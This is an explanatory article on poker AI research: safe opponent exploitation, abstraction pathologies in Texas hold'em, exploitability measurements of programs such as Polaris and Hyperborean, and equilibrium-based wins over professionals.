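| 0.3 | 6.2 | 28 | 1.6 | 35 |
| 0.7 | 6.0 | 42 | −27.2 | 134 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 55 | −88.9 | 981 |

At a weight of 0.3, using only the estimated hands raised winnings by about a fifth and slightly lowered exploitability. Predicting the opponent's actions reduced winnings at every weight tested. A strong opponent makes only small errors, so acting on even a slightly wrong prediction can lose more than exploiting those errors would win.

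The improvement was small in Leduc hold'em because both the blueprint and the opponents were already close to equilibrium. In Flop hold'em, a shortened form of Texas hold'em, the method earned about as much as a restricted Nash response for the whole game, was much less exploitable and needed far less computing time.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* loosens the definition of safety. Its method, OX-Search, may use any strategy that is no more exploitable than the blueprint, a standard the paper calls adaptation safety. The paper argues that the usual standard is too strict in large games, where the blueprint is already exploitable.

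Its example is a rock-paper-scissors player whose blueprint chooses paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. She loses an average of 1/4 a round to an opponent who always plays scissors. If she switches the probabilities of rock and paper, she wins an average of 1/4 a round from him, and her exploitability is still 1/4.

How much this standard protects her depends on her blueprint. If her blueprint is to always play rock, its exploitability is 1, the highest possible in the game, so every strategy is adaptation-safe for her. The standard also applies to each strategy separately. An opponent who keeps changing his play could win 1/4 from the first player round after round, though he could have done the same against her blueprint.

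In both Leduc and Flop hold'em, OX-Search was less exploitable than its blueprint, even with an inaccurate opponent model. It earned about as much as the 2022 method in Leduc and more in Flop hold'em. A version of the restricted Nash response earned more in Leduc when the model was nearly correct, but fell behind as the model's errors grew.

### Approximating Texas hold'em

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player game with fixed bet sizes, has about 10¹⁸ game states, so for years programs had to rely on simplified versions. Waugh showed with a small game that a more detailed version may not give a better strategy, although researchers had generally assumed it would.

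| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the row player chooses B with probability p, she averages 7 against a, 2 + 8p against b, 8 − 3p against c and 6p against d. Her equilibrium strategy is p = 8/9, which guarantees her an average of at least 16/3, or about 5.33.

Suppose she first solves a version in which the column player has only a and b. Any p of at least 5/8 then appears to guarantee 7, and all of these strategies average at least 3.75 in the real game. If she makes the version more realistic by adding c, her only equilibrium strategy is p = 6/11. It appears to guarantee 6.36, but in the real game it averages only 3.27 against d, because adding c makes her choose A more often and A does poorly against d.

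Waugh found similar cases in Leduc hold'em, but for some time nobody could check for them in Texas hold'em because finding the best response to a single strategy took too long. Johanson and his co-authors then reduced the calculation to 76 days of processor time, or about a day on 72 processors. In their tests, more detailed versions of the game consistently gave less exploitable strategies.

They also found that as a program solved a simplified game more and more precisely, the exploitability of its strategy in the real game fell at first and then slowly rose. The strategy was adapting to features that exist only in the simplified version.

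The same technique showed how far leading programs were from equilibrium. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Professionals generally aim to win at least 50 thousandths per hand.

| Strategy | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean, 2010 (less exploitable of two versions) | 135 |
| Polaris, 2008 (five component strategies) | 227–264 |
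| Rockhopper, 2010 | 300 |
| PULPO, 2010 | 399 |
| Littlerock, 2010 | 422 |
| Always fold | 750 |
| Always call | 1,163 |
| Always raise | 3,698 |

As in Waugh's tournament, the least exploitable program did not necessarily win. Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean but beat it by 3 a hand, with a margin of error of 2. PULPO won the 2010 competition for total winnings. Its designers had accepted higher exploitability to do better against weak opponents.

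Polaris's designers similarly computed some of its strategies as if winning a hand paid 7% more than it really did, which made the strategies bet more aggressively. They expected these strategies to earn more from weak opponents but to be more exploitable. One of them was instead less exploitable than the unmodified strategy, at 227 compared with 235. Johanson suggests that the change may have hidden some of the errors caused by simplifying the game.

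By 2015, Johanson and three colleagues had essentially solved limit hold'em. Their three-month computation reduced exploitability to just under one thousandth of a big blind per hand. The standard deviation is about 6 big blinds per hand, so an opponent playing a perfect best response would need about 144 million hands before his expected gain reached twice the standard deviation of his total winnings.

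### Beating professionals without modelling them

Polaris beat professionals in 2008, even though a best response to it would have won more than four times what a professional usually aims to win. Waugh describes Polaris's victory as the first statistically significant win by a poker program over human professionals.

Computing a best response requires knowing the program's whole strategy, but its opponents saw only the hands they played. Luck also makes it hard to tell whether a counterstrategy works. A professional who had found a way to win 50 a hand would need 57,600 hands before the expected gain reached twice the standard deviation. Each mistake the professionals made lost them chips on average, whether or not the program detected it.

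The same approach worked in no-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets. In 2016, DeepStack won about 490 thousandths of a big blind per hand from 33 professionals over roughly 44,000 hands. In 2017, Libratus won 147 thousandths per hand from four leading specialists over 120,000 hands. These results can't be used to rank the programs because they played different opponents. Both programs recalculated parts of their strategy during play, but the calculations were designed to approximate an equilibrium, not to predict a particular opponent's errors.

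These matches show that equilibrium play can win a lot from strong humans, but not how much more a strategy designed to exploit them would have won. To calculate that, researchers would need the professionals' complete strategies, including what they would have done with cards they never held. In Leduc hold'em, the weak players are programs whose probability of choosing each action is known, so researchers can calculate the difference.

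The newest methods for exploiting opponents have not closed this gap. Li and Huang's program must compute the exact exploitability of each strategy it considers. That calculation takes 3 milliseconds in Leduc hold'em, but it took Johanson 76 days of processor time in limit hold'em. Li and Huang suggest looking for reliable approximations that would work in full-sized poker. Murgoci and colleagues also tested only Kuhn and Leduc poker, and they expect it to be harder to design a useful range of weak training opponents for Texas hold'em.

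Language models may be a new kind of opponent. Li and Huang cite a 2026 system in which language models play strong poker without special training or a game-solving program. Murgoci and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark as evidence that language models still struggle against dedicated poker programs, especially those that play close to equilibrium.
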